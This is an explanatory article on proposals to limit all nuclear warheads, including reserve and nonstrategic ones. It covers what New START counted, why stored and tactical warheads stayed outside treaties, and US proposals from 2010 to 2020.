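# Proposals to cap all nuclear warheads, including reserve and nonstrategic ones

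## The parts of a nuclear stockpile and what New START counted

A nuclear warhead is the explosive device that a missile, bomb or other delivery system carries, and counts of warheads normally include bombs. Nine states own nuclear warheads. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running tally by the Federation of American Scientists, puts the world total at about 12,187 at the beginning of 2026, down from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986. The United States and Russia own about 86 percent of today's warheads.

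Washington and Moscow have negotiated limits on nuclear forces for more than half a century. Their treaties on long-range weapons restricted bombers, missile launchers (silos, submarine tubes and vehicles) and eventually the warheads loaded on them. A total cap is a numerical limit on all of a state's warheads, whatever their range or location, and none of these treaties set one. The United States has sought such a cap repeatedly since 2010. How much it would add depends on which warheads New START, the last of these treaties, already covered.

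### Deployed, reserve, nonstrategic and retired warheads

Strategic warheads go on long-range delivery systems: intercontinental ballistic missiles, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers. Nonstrategic warheads, also called tactical, go on shorter-range systems. The label depends more on the delivery system than on the warhead. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists the American B61-12 bomb under strategic forces when a B-2 bomber would drop it and under nonstrategic forces when an F-35A fighter would.

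Most deployed strategic warheads are on missiles in silos or aboard submarines, though Russia also has truck-mounted missiles. According to *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), the United States has about 400 warheads on land-based missiles and 970 on submarines. The submarines based at Kitsap, in Washington State, carry more of these warheads than any other American base has. Neither country's bombers carry nuclear weapons in normal times, but each country keeps some at its bomber bases, where crews could load them quickly. The Federation's analysts classify those weapons as deployed, although New START did not.

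Reserve warheads are usable but in storage, and the Federation's analysts also call them "nondeployed". Many of them exist because missiles carry fewer warheads than they could. Each of the 400 American land-based missiles has one warhead, though half can take up to three. Kristensen and Korda count another 400 stored warheads for these missiles. The American submarine missile can carry eight warheads and averages four or five. Russia has also reduced the number of warheads on its missiles. Putting stored warheads back on missiles is called uploading. American planners describe their reserve as a hedge against technical failures or political surprises.

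Some reserve warheads are not ready for use. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) counts both active and inactive warheads as part of the stockpile. Active warheads have their tritium bottles installed, while inactive ones are kept at a depot with the bottles removed. Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts the explosion, decays within years, so crews have to replace it.

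The United States has about 200 nonstrategic weapons, all of them B61-12 bombs. Kristensen and Korda think that 100 to 120 of these are at six or seven air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Türkiye and possibly the United Kingdom. Allied aircraft would carry some of them, but the US Air Force keeps custody. The rest are in storage in the United States. Russia has many more nonstrategic warheads, for ships and submarines, aircraft, army missiles, and air, coastal and missile defense. The Russian government and Western intelligence both say that all of these warheads are in storage facilities, away from their delivery systems, though some of the facilities are close to operational bases. Belarus may be an exception. Its president claimed in December 2024 that the country was hosting dozens of Russian nuclear weapons, and by the end of 2025 a depot near Asipovichy had gained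 fences, a rail transfer point and radiation monitors. As of January 2026, however, Kristensen and Korda knew of no conclusive public evidence that warheads were there.

Retired warheads have left military service and await dismantlement. By the Department of Energy's definition, they are not functional and not part of the stockpile. The Department of Defense has custody of the American stockpile, while the Department of Energy has custody of the retired warheads. Most of the warheads in the large underground store at Kirtland, south of Albuquerque, are retired and waiting to be dismantled at the Pantex plant in Texas. The wait can be long, because the United States dismantled an average of more than 1,000 warheads a year in the 1990s but only 69 in fiscal year 2023. Dismantling leaves plutonium cores, nearly 20,000 of which are stored at Pantex. Kristensen and Korda suspect that about 340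 warheads of one missile type are in long-term storage outside the stockpile, for reuse in a newer model rather than dismantlement.

China's arsenal fits these categories only loosely. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) believe that China stores nearly all of its warheads apart from their launchers. They also doubt that the leadership would give warheads to the military in normal times, given President Xi Jinping's purge of senior officers, so even the term "military stockpile" may be slightly inaccurate. China regards all its nuclear weapons as strategic, while the US military classes the medium- and intermediate-range ones as nonstrategic.

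### Current numbers, declared and estimated

The first seven rows below are estimates for January 2026 from Kristensen and Korda. The last two are official figures.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic, on missiles | 1,370 | 1,596 | 34 |
| Strategic, at bomber bases | 300 | 200 | – |
| Strategic, in reserve | 1,830 | 810 | 586 |
| Nonstrategic | 200 | 1,794 | none listed separately |
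| Stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Retired | 1,342 | 1,020 | – |
| Total inventory | 5,042 | 5,420 | 620 |
| Latest official stockpile figure | 3,748 (September 2023) | none | none |
| Last official New START warhead count | 1,419 (March 2023) | 1,549 (September 2022) | not a party |

Very little of this information comes from the governments concerned. The United States declared a stockpile of 3,748 warheads as of September 2023, and that was still the latest disclosure it could cite when it defended its record on openness at the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in May 2026 (United States, 2026). The declaration does not divide the total into deployed and reserve warheads, and for nonstrategic weapons it gives only a trend, a fall of more than 90 percent since 1991. Russia's official warhead numbers came from New START and covered only what the treaty counted. China has never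 disclosed the size of its arsenal.

Even the American figures are uncertain. In 2024 the Department of Energy reported about 2,000 retired warheads, about 650 more than the estimate in the table. Dismantlement at roughly the recent pace would explain only part of that difference, so one of the two numbers is probably off by several hundred.

The largest uncertainty concerns Russia's nonstrategic warheads. For several years the US government has estimated that Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000, and in March 2026 US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, gave a figure of "up to 2,000". The American statement of May 2026 said they number "in the thousands", which fits only the top of that range. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate about 1,794 but say they do not have high confidence in that figure. Nearly all the delivery systems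 can also carry conventional warheads, so an analyst who assigned a nuclear warhead to each would overcount. Many of the weapons are also decades old, and outsiders cannot tell which are still active.

The SIPRI figures closely match those of the Federation of American Scientists, but the same people produce both, so the match is not independent confirmation. These are the best public estimates available, though those for Russia and China rest partly on US intelligence that nobody outside the government can check. Kristensen and colleagues raised their Russian nonstrategic figure this year after Strategic Command published a total of about 4,600 Russian warheads. For China, they estimate 620 warheads, in line with the Pentagon's figure in the low 600s, although they can reproduce that figure from the forces they observe only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new missile silos.

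### The three limits in New START

The United States and Russia signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. Each side had seven years to get under the limits. By the treaty text, which *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints, neither could then exceed:

- 1,550 warheads on deployed intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles, plus the warheads "counted for" deployed heavy bombers;
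- 700 deployed missiles of those two kinds and deployed heavy bombers;
- 800 launchers for such missiles and heavy bombers, deployed and nondeployed.

In the limit of 800, "nondeployed" refers to hardware such as an empty silo, a submarine tube without a missile or a bomber at a repair plant. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* notes that the limit also covered test launchers. Stored warheads did not count toward any of the three limits, so either country could have doubled its stored warheads without breaking the treaty. The treaty did not limit the number of spare missiles either, although it restricted where each side could keep them. Negotiators left stored warheads out in large part because satellites can see silos and submarines but not the contents of a bunker.

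Under the 1,550 limit, each reentry vehicle (the shell that protects a warhead on its way back through the atmosphere) on a deployed missile counted as one warhead, and inspectors could visit bases to confirm the numbers. Each bomber also counted as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry. A B-52H can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles and a B-2A up to 16 bombs. Russia's Tu-95MS can carry 14 cruise missiles and its Tu-160 can carry 12. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the United States has about 805 weapons for its 65 nuclear-capable bombers and Russia about 586 for its 60. Those 1,391 weapons could add at most 125 to the two countries' combined count under the treaty.

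The table can be used to estimate how much of each stockpile fell under the limit. The United States has about 1,370 warheads on missiles and normally about 50 deployed bombers. The treaty counted each deployed bomber as one warhead, so the total is roughly 1,420, close to the 1,419 the United States last declared. That is 38 percent of its stockpile of 3,700.

The Russian figures are harder to reconcile with the treaty. The estimated 1,596 warheads on Russia's missiles exceed the limit of 1,550 even without bombers, yet Kristensen and colleagues judge that Russia appears to have stayed within the limits. The most likely explanation is an error in the estimate, though the State Department reported in January 2025 that Russia might have gone slightly over for parts of 2024. Russia's last declaration, 1,549, is 35 percent of the estimated 4,400 warheads in its stockpile. Using the full American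 range of 1,000 to 2,000 for Russia's nonstrategic warheads, instead of a single estimate, puts the share anywhere from 34 to 43 percent. American officials, who count differently, have cited very different figures: 92 percent of their own arsenal and 45 percent of Russia's.

So the limit covered somewhat more than a third of each country's stockpile, and a little over a quarter of each inventory when retired warheads are included. China was never a party to the treaty. If it had been, the same rules would have counted perhaps 34 of its 620 warheads, about 5 percent.

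The two parties' shares are close, but the warheads outside the limit were mostly of different types. About four fifths of the uncounted warheads in the American stockpile were strategic warheads in reserve, available for upload, while more than 60 percent of the uncounted Russian warheads were nonstrategic. A cap on reserve warheads alone would therefore have constrained mainly the United States, and a cap on nonstrategic warheads alone would have constrained almost only Russia.

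New START was to last ten years, with an extension of up to five, which Russia and the United States used in full. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, having released no data since September 2022, and the United States published its last count in May 2023. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the central limits for a year after the treaty expired, but the United States turned him down. Both countries remained parties until 5 February 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), when the treaty expired with no successor. That left no limit on the number of strategic weapons the two could deploy. Knox (2026) pointed out shortly beforehand, in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, that the world had not faced this situation since 1972.

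## Why stored and nonstrategic warheads were left out of treaties

### Counting what satellites could see

In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union had to guess at the size of each other's nuclear forces. The Soviet government relied mainly on spies, while the Americans flew U-2 aircraft over Soviet territory and monitored electronic signals. As Pikayev recounts in *Transparency and security in Russian–US nuclear relations*, the United States overestimated first the Soviet bomber force and then the missile force, and built weapons it did not need. Satellites gave far better information from the early 1960s. The two governments first agreed to limit strategic weapons in the SALT agreements of 1972 and 1979. Each checked the other's compliance with its own satellites and other remote sensors, known as national technical means, and neither was allowed to interfere with the other's.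 The agreements limited silos, submarines and bombers because satellites could find them.

There were other reasons to count launchers. Hafemeister, in *US nuclear security cooperation with Russia and transparency*, argues that launchers were a better measure of danger than warhead totals because both sides worried most about warheads that could arrive quickly and accurately from far away. American missiles and bombers also typically cost ten times as much to develop, build and maintain as the warheads they carried, so a country that had destroyed its launchers could not easily rebuild its force. Neither government would have accepted the inspections that a limit on warheads required.

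Most of the reasons for leaving these warheads out made sense while the arsenals were huge. Fetter pointed out in the 1999 article *A Comprehensive Transparency Regime For Warheads and Fissile Materials* that stored warheads matter more as deployed numbers fall. A few hundred extra warheads make little difference when each side has several thousand deployed, but they could make a large difference when each has 1,000 or fewer.

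Negotiators assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, and the official total was that number multiplied by the number of missiles deployed. Fifty missiles of a type rated at ten warheads counted as 500, however many they actually carried. START I, which the two countries signed in July 1991, allowed each side 6,000 warheads counted this way, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. Inspectors could make ten visits a year to check that a missile did not carry more than its rated number. The hosts put an opaque cover over the warheads, with a bulge for each one, and the inspectors counted the bulges. New START kept a fixed number per vehicle only for bombers.

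This method cannot count a warhead that has no launcher. When a country scrapped a missile, its warheads dropped out of the count and went back into storage. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team for New START, notes in her introduction to *Everything Counts* (Pomper, Alberque and colleagues, 2022) that such warheads counted as "eliminated" under the treaties even though their owner could use them again. After the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, the United States destroyed its Pershing II missiles and, according to Hafemeister, used their warheads to build new B61 bombs.

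Attribution also fails for launchers that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, as nearly all launchers for nonstrategic warheads can. The INF Treaty avoided the problem by banning a whole class of missile, whatever warhead it carried. This worked because both countries were willing to do without those missiles, but neither would give up its fighter aircraft or warships in the same way. The problem has since become worse. Nikolai Sokov, who wrote the chapter on Russia for Pomper and colleagues, says the Soviet Union gave its nuclear and conventional air-launched cruise missiles different attachment joints. The modern Russian pair, the Kh-101 and the Kh-102, differ only in the warhead.

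### What each side wanted to keep

The counting method left out stored and nonstrategic warheads, and both governments had reasons to keep it that way. The main American reason was to preserve a reserve. START II, a 1993 treaty that never entered into force, would have cut deployed strategic warheads to 3,500 a side. Fetter reported that the United States planned to keep more than 5,000 additional strategic warheads in storage, along with nuclear components for another 5,000. Many of the stored warheads would have fitted existing missiles with little or no modification. Russian officials worried that the United States could put them back on missiles very quickly, and Fetter agreed that Russia would have considerably less capacity to do the same. American officials doubted that Russian democracy would last.

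A plan is only indirect evidence of a motive, but a government that intended to store more warheads than it deployed was unlikely to want a limit on stored ones. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno was more explicit on 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, when he told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the United States still had nondeployed nuclear capacity that the president could draw on. He presented this as an advantage in the speech, which appears in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*.

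Russia's main reason was that its conventional forces were weak. During the Cold War NATO had been the weaker side, and in the late 1960s it had about 7,000 American nuclear weapons in Europe to offset Soviet superiority on the ground. After 1991 Russia was the weaker side. In the mid-1990s, as NATO prepared to expand, Russian officials and experts discussed relying on short-range nuclear weapons, but President Boris Yeltsin's government continued to reserve nuclear weapons for a global war.

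In Sokov's account, the change came in 1999, when NATO bombed Serbia over Kosovo without authorization from the UN Security Council. Serbia's army never got to fight on a battlefield, and Russian officers thought theirs would do little better if NATO intervened in Chechnya. In an exercise that year, Russian troops held out against a simulated NATO attack on Kaliningrad for only a few days before the scenario moved to limited nuclear strikes. The military doctrine of 2000 gave nuclear weapons a role in regional wars. In 2003, the defense ministry indicated that they would keep this role until Russia had long-range precision weapons comparable to the American ones.

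This motive is real, but people often overstate how much it explains. It became policy only in 2000, so it cannot be the main reason for anything Russia refused in 1995. It also does not explain the size of the arsenal. Sokov infers from exercises held between 2000 and 2013 that Russian plans called for 10 to 20 nuclear weapons, mostly on longer-range bombers and missiles. He thinks some of the remaining warheads were inherited from the Soviet Union and have no specific mission. The navy is a partial exception, because it saw no hope of facing the US Navy without nuclear weapons.

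A desire for secrecy was an older motive. Pikayev argues that the Soviet Union avoided openness in the 1950s and 1960s partly because it would have revealed how far behind the United States it was, and that cooperation began only when the two strategic arsenals were roughly equal. By the 1990s Russia was again the weaker party, and many Russians suspected that inspections would mainly help the stronger side spy.

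### The pledges of 1991 and 1992

The first large cuts in nonstrategic warheads came without a treaty. After the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, President George H. W. Bush feared that Soviet warheads might fall into the wrong hands while diplomats negotiated. The fear was reasonable, since at about that time bombers sent to collect nuclear warheads from Azerbaijan took off just as an armed militia was approaching the base. On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would withdraw all its ground- and sea-launched tactical nuclear weapons, and destroy all the ground-launched ones and about half of the sea-launched ones. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, replied with similar promises within ten days, and Boris Yeltsin extended them in January 1992. These pledges are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

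Russia promised to destroy all its warheads for tactical land-based missiles, artillery and mines, half of those for air-defense missiles and tactical aircraft, and a third of those it took off ships. Much of the rest was to go into central storage. By May 1992 all Soviet tactical warheads were back on Russian territory, and by the middle of the year the United States had begun dismantling more than 3,000 of its own. A negotiated treaty would almost certainly have taken longer.

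The pledges were made quickly, and nobody could check whether they were carried out. They were not legally binding and included no data exchange or inspections. The US Central Intelligence Agency could only estimate that Russia was due to destroy between 5,000 and 15,000 warheads. The text also did not define "central storage." The Americans took it to mean depots far from the launchers, while the Russians took it to mean any depot run by the defense ministry's nuclear directorate, including some at naval bases beside the ships. The Russian navy practiced moving warheads on board within hours, and American protests went unanswered.

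People still disagree about whether Russia kept its pledges. In 2000 it reported that it had met several of them. In 2002 it said a lack of money would delay the rest until 2004, and in October 2004 it announced that it no longer considered itself bound by them. Sokov thinks Russia apparently made the promised cuts and even exceeded them. DiNanno told the Geneva conference that Russia had failed to remove or destroy its shorter-range systems and had instead expanded them.

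Public estimates support Sokov on the overall scale of the reductions. They put the arsenal at 15,000 to 21,700 nonstrategic warheads in 1991 and about 1,900 in 2021, a fall of roughly 90 percent. DiNanno's claim about modernization is better supported, since Russia has brought back some types of weapon it had given up. It is impossible to establish whether Russia kept each pledge, because some pledges covered half or a third of a stockpile whose size it had not declared.

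### The stockpile data talks of 1994 and 1995

During its 1992 debate on START I, the U.S. Senate adopted an amendment by Senator Joseph Biden that told the president to seek a way of monitoring the number of stockpiled warheads "in connection with any further agreement" on strategic arms. START II was nearly finished by then, so officials took the condition to apply to the treaty after it.

Talks on the subject began anyway in January 1994, when Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton set up a working group on making reductions transparent and hard to reverse. In September they agreed to exchange detailed information on their countries' total stockpiles. The Atomic Energy Act was an obstacle at first because it restricts sharing classified nuclear data with countries that are not allies, but Congress amended it to allow a special agreement with Russia.

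In May 1995 the presidents went further and promised to negotiate a regular exchange of stockpile data, along with mutual monitoring of stored material from dismantled warheads. But the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Joint Statement on the Transparency and Irreversibility* (1995) ends with the condition that neither side would hand over any information until arrangements to protect it were in force, so either government could stop the process by not completing those arrangements.

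In June the United States proposed that the two sides confidentially exchange their current totals of warheads and fissile material (the plutonium and highly enriched uranium from which warheads are made), the number of warheads dismantled each year since 1980, and the amount of fissile material produced each year since 1970. Fetter called this "modest". Russia's assistant minister of atomic energy, Vladislav Balamutov, reportedly rejected it as "too comprehensive". Russia then declined to complete the agreement on protecting data, and the talks were over by the end of 1995.

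The Russian government never explained its decision in public, so every account of its motives is partly guesswork. In *The Next Wave* (2000), Bunn blames the tradition of secrecy that Russia inherited from the tsars and the Communists, but he also faults Washington. Many American officials were just as unwilling to open their own facilities to Russians, and the US government never offered a strategic or financial incentive large enough to overcome Russian reluctance. Other American experts thought the agenda was too ambitious. They may have been right, since the June proposal asked for 15 years of dismantlement records and 25 years of production records in addition to the totals. The totals were the part a cap would have needed, but Russia did not offer those on their own.

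### Helsinki and the case for waiting

Clinton and Yeltsin tried again in Helsinki in March 1997. Their *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Parameters on Future Reduction in Nuclear Forces* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1997) outlined a START III treaty limiting each side to 2,000 to 2,500 strategic warheads by the end of 2007. The treaty would also include measures on "the transparency of strategic nuclear warhead inventories and the destruction of strategic nuclear warheads", which no strategic arms treaty had contained. For tactical weapons, the presidents agreed only that experts would "explore, as separate issues" possible measures, including ways to build confidence.

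The statement responded to Russia's fear that the United States would upload its reserve warheads and to American worry about how little was known of Russia's tactical warheads. But its loose wording could have meant that each side would destroy only the strategic warheads it removed under START III. Hafemeister and Fetter both objected that this would achieve little if other stored warheads, or newly made ones, could replace them. Hadley (1998) also found that the English word "warhead" and its Russian counterpart did not clearly refer to the nuclear explosive device. Fetter considered the statement in some ways a step back from 1994 and 1995, when the presidents had told their experts to start work immediately on exchanging data about entire stockpiles.

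Some of the strongest supporters of a total count advised waiting. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) recommended that treaties eventually include every nuclear warhead "regardless of type, function, stage of assembly, associated delivery vehicle, or basing mode". But it advised the United States and Russia to first cut deployed warheads to about 2,000 under existing inspection rules, leaving stored and nonstrategic warheads aside "for a brief time". Two years later, Fetter similarly suggested pursuing START III and warhead transparency on separate tracks.

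The advice was sensible if START III was close, and in 1997 it may have looked close. But the Helsinki statement made the negotiations conditional on START II, and the Russian parliament kept postponing ratification, for instance in December 1998 in response to American air strikes on Iraq. Washington had not settled its position on warhead transparency either. According to an official American account reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the executive branch was still developing options.

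A dispute over missile defense ended START II. In June 2002 the United States withdrew from the treaty that limited such defenses, and Russia declared the next day that it was no longer bound by START II. A month earlier, Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin had signed a short treaty that limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 operational strategic warheads. That treaty had no provision for monitoring stored warheads, despite the Senate's 1992 condition.

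### Technical difficulty or lack of interest

In 2009 and 2010, the negotiators of New START also left stored and nonstrategic warheads for a later treaty. There is little public evidence of why. *New START and Tactical Nuclear Weapons* (2010), a fact sheet from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group that wanted the Senate to approve the treaty, says there was "not sufficient time" to deal with nonstrategic weapons. START I was due to expire in December 2009. DiNanno, a critic of the treaty, says the American negotiators saw the problem but were "unable to secure an agreement". Both could be true, if the Americans raised the subject and dropped it when the Russians would not agree. Gottemoeller says more generally that the two countries had never tried to limit warheads directly because the places where they store, handle and maintain them are so sensitive.

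Her explanation has some historical support. Between 1967 and 1969, the US government tested whether inspectors could confirm the destruction of warheads. The inspectors watched workers at four American plants take apart 40 real warheads and 32 fakes, with almost nothing hidden from them. The final report concluded that inspections of this kind would reveal classified information, but that redesigned facilities and equipment could protect it. That finding was of little use to the US and Soviet governments for the next two decades, because neither would accept foreign inspectors at its nuclear sites. Technical difficulty is an adequate explanation for leaving stored warheads out of treaties before the INF Treaty introduced on-site inspections.

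The difficulty of verification is a weaker explanation for the 1990s. American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together under more than 50 contracts on ways to monitor dismantlement, and showed that they could take radiation measurements of classified objects without revealing secrets. This work continued after the official talks had collapsed. Hidden warheads remained a serious problem, and the National Academy of Sciences conceded that no system could rule them out completely. That is a reason to be careful about low limits, but it does not explain why Russia would not exchange warhead totals in 1995, since the exchange required no instruments.

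Russia did accept checks when it had something to gain. In 1992 Ukraine stopped sending Soviet tactical warheads back to Russia, and the transfers resumed only after Moscow agreed to dismantle the warheads and signed a protocol on accounting for them. Later in the decade, when the United States was buying uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, an advance payment of $100 million made it easier to agree on closer monitoring. But Russia refused to let Americans into its four main warhead assembly and dismantlement plants, even though those plants lost American help with security as a result.

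On balance, both governments' lack of interest explains the omission of these warheads from treaties after 1991 better than technical difficulty does. The 2002 treaty is the clearest American example, because the laboratories had done years of joint work by then and Washington chose not to use it. Each government wanted to limit the other's surplus warheads, but neither offered to limit its own in exchange. The Helsinki statement came closest to such a trade, but it placed the American reserve under START III and treated Russia's tactical warheads as a separate issue.

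## US proposals to limit every warhead, 2010 to 2020

### Obama's aim and the Senate's condition

When President Barack Obama signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010, he went further than the Helsinki statement by saying he hoped the next talks with Russia would reduce "both our strategic and tactical weapons, including non-deployed weapons" (White House, *Signing of New START Nuclear Arms Treaty with Russia*, 2010). That would have put the American reserve and Russia's tactical warheads into one negotiation. Steven Pifer, a former State Department official, later said at a public event that the two countries would have been negotiating over their entire arsenals for the first time (Brookings Institution, *U.S. Nuclear Arms Control Policy*, 2014). The talks of 1994 and 1995 had also covered whole stockpiles, but only to exchange data about them.

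Obama spoke of reductions but did not mention a total or give a date. Separate limits on deployed, reserve and tactical warheads would have met his aim just as well as a single cap would. President Dmitry Medvedev, who signed for Russia, was more concerned with American missile defenses and said Russia would watch how they developed.

Two thirds of the senators voting have to approve a treaty, so Obama needed Republican votes. A common Republican objection was that New START did nothing about tactical weapons. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee had responded with a sentence calling on the president to pursue an agreement on them. George LeMieux, a Republican senator from Florida, wanted more, and on 20 December 2010 he moved to require talks in the treaty itself. *Amendment No. 4847* (2010), printed in the Congressional Record, would have added a paragraph to the treaty's first article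 committing both countries to "enter into negotiations within one year of ratification" to address the disparity between their nonstrategic stockpiles, in line with the pledges of 1991 and 1992. The talks were not to include missile defenses.

LeMieux told the Senate that Russia had 3,000 tactical weapons and the United States 300. Adding the 1,500 or so strategic weapons that New START allowed each side, he got 4,500 for Russia and 1,800 for the United States. He also argued that tactical weapons were the easiest for terrorists to steal, and compared the treaty to a gun treaty that covered rifles and shotguns but not pistols. His totals left out reserve warheads. The American stockpile still held 4,804 warheads in 2013, so his US total omitted well over half of it.

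John Kerry, who led the treaty's supporters, said he completely agreed with LeMieux's intention. But Russia would have to accept any change to the text, and Kerry expected this to restart the negotiations. He argued that passing New START first was the way to get Russia to negotiate on tactical weapons. Senator Robert Casey quoted Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, who called the treaty a necessary stepping stone to such talks. LeMieux replied that if the Russian parliament would not even agree to talks within a year, the Senate would learn something about Russia's good faith.

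The amendment failed by 35 votes to 62, according to the Congressional Record. Its opponents suspected it was a poison pill, an amendment designed to kill the treaty, and the later vote gives that suspicion some support. All 26 senators who voted against New START two days later, including LeMieux, had backed his amendment. However, some of them might have voted for an amended treaty.

The U.S. Senate (2010) approved New START on 22 December by 71 votes to 26, subject to conditions that bound the president. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Approves New START* counts 13 Republicans among the 71. Condition 12 dealt with tactical weapons. Before the treaty could enter into force, the president had to certify two things:

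- that the United States "will seek to initiate" negotiations with Russia, after consulting its NATO allies and "not later than one year after the entry into force" of New START, with the aim of an agreement that would "address the disparity" between the two countries' tactical stockpiles and "secure and reduce tactical nuclear weapons in a verifiable manner";
- that it was American policy that these negotiations "shall not include defensive missile systems".

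The president also had to report to the Senate every year on what he had done to conclude such an agreement and why he had not yet succeeded. The Senate also urged him to work with Russia on measures to give each side more confidence in the other's accounting of its tactical weapons.

The one-year deadline and the exclusion of missile defense appear in LeMieux's amendment but not in the committee's sentence. But LeMieux's amendment would have required Russia to negotiate, while the condition required only that the American president try. The condition was also much narrower than Obama's aim, because it left out the reserve. The president had to ask Russia to cut weapons of which it had far more than the United States, and he could not offer limits on missile defense in return, whereas Obama's wider agenda gave him something to trade.

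### The proposals of 2012 and 2013

Nine days before the Senate's one-year deadline of 5 February 2012, Rose Gottemoeller, by then an assistant secretary of state, described a possible trade in an interview for *Still Hope for Arms Control?* (Dempsey 2012). The journalist Judy Dempsey asked her why Russia should agree to cut its tactical weapons. Gottemoeller answered that the Russians had always worried about how many warheads the United States could upload, and that this "could be a part of the picture for future negotiations". She repeated that Obama wanted to reduce deployed strategic, nondeployed strategic and nonstrategic weapons in the next round, and said she hoped to discuss transparency measures before formal negotiations began.

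Neither government had offered this exchange in the 1990s. But Gottemoeller added that she was not making an official proposal. NATO was still reviewing its nuclear policy, and she expected conclusions only at its summit in May. Statements of this kind could easily satisfy the condition that the United States should "seek to initiate" negotiations.

Obama made his next offer in Berlin in June 2013, when he said that the United States was willing to negotiate a cut of up to one third in deployed strategic warheads from the New START level. The full cut would have lowered the limit from 1,550 to a little over 1,000. Existing inspections could have verified the lower limit, which made it easier to negotiate than any limit that included stored warheads. But the proposal made no progress toward limiting every warhead, because it covered only warheads that were already limited, and the United States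 or Russia could have met it by moving about 500 of them into storage.

Russia did not take up the offer. In December 2014 Gottemoeller told the Brookings audience that it was "still on the table", but that Moscow had avoided talks since New START took effect. Russian officials had wanted to settle several issues first, including missile defense and American nuclear weapons in Europe. They had also insisted that both sides finish carrying out New START, which would take until February 2018. She thought the list of conditions was "serving a blocking function". The crisis over Ukraine made matters worse in 2014, but she and Pifer agreed that the process had stalled before it.

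No negotiation on tactical or reserve warheads began under Obama. Kerry's forecast was wrong, since passing New START did not lead Russia to negotiate. LeMieux's paragraph would probably not have worked either. Even if Russia had accepted it, Russia could have met a duty to "enter into negotiations" by sending a delegation to repeat its conditions.

### The American terms of August 2020

President Donald Trump revived the idea in April 2019, when he called for arms control covering every type of Russian nuclear weapon and including China. This time Russia openly wanted something from the United States, an extension of New START. The treaty was due to expire on 5 February 2021 unless the two presidents agreed to extend it, for up to five years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Status of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Talks* (2020), Putin had indicated in December 2019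 that he would extend it for the full five years without preconditions.

Trump's envoy for arms control, Marshall Billingslea, at first suggested there would be no extension unless China joined the talks, which China declined to do. In July Billingslea said the United States would "contemplate an extension" if Russia agreed to negotiate limits on its shorter-range nuclear weapons and new kinds of long-range ones. Russian and American experts met in Vienna from 28 to 30 July to discuss nuclear doctrine, warheads that no treaty limited, transparency and verification.

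Billingslea set out fuller terms on 18 August, after two days of talks in Vienna with Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister. *U.S. Modifies Arms Control Aims with Russia* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reported that he would recommend extending New START only if Russia accepted a political framework for the next treaty. The framework had to cover all warheads and allow China to join later. He also wanted to correct what he considered weaknesses in New START's verification, such as too few inspections and too little exchange of missile test data.

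Billingslea gave few details of how the framework would treat stored and tactical warheads. He expected "a hybrid approach" that would keep the limits on strategic systems and add some way to ensure that the overall inventory stayed "static". Combining the two makes sense because a cap on the total alone would let a country move warheads from storage onto missiles. New START alone would have left stored and tactical warheads unlimited.

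He warned that if Russia did not accept the terms before the American election on 3 November, the United States might demand more for an extension. If Russia never accepted, the United States would let New START expire and promptly add warheads to its strategic forces. Those warheads would come from the American reserve, which a total cap was supposed to limit. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that month that buying enough new missiles, submarines and bombers to return to START I levels could cost up to $439 billion initially. Loading more warheads onto existing missiles and bombers would cost less.

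Ryabkov replied that "any additions" to New START were impossible for political and procedural reasons, and that Russia would not accept just any terms for an extension. Billingslea ruled out bargaining over missile defense. Reif and Bugos noted that the administration had not said what it would offer Russia for agreeing to the framework. In practice, it was offering the extension, which Russia wanted but thought the United States needed just as much.

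### The offers of October 2020

By October the administration had set most of these demands aside. It wanted to extend New START for a short time and freeze both countries' warheads for the same period. The freeze would limit Russia's tactical weapons, as the United States wanted, and leave the other problems for later. Trump's national security adviser, Robert O'Brien, met Nikolai Patrushev, the secretary of Russia's Security Council, in Geneva on 2 October. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Disagree on Prospect for Arms Control Deal* reports that Billingslea and Ryabkov met in Helsinki on 5 October, and the Congressional Research Service mentions a meeting between them on 12 October.

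On 13 October Billingslea said the administration believed there was "an agreement in principle at the highest levels of our two governments". He called it a "gentleman's agreement" and said it still had to "percolate down" through the Russian system until Ryabkov had authority to negotiate. American officials thought the presidents could sign a deal before the election.

Ryabkov denied there was any such agreement. He called the freeze "unacceptable for us", because Russia would discuss warheads only together with missile defense and other American weapons. He said that if the Americans wanted to report an agreement with Russia before their election, "they're not getting that". The Russian Foreign Ministry described the American account of the talks as a "delusion".

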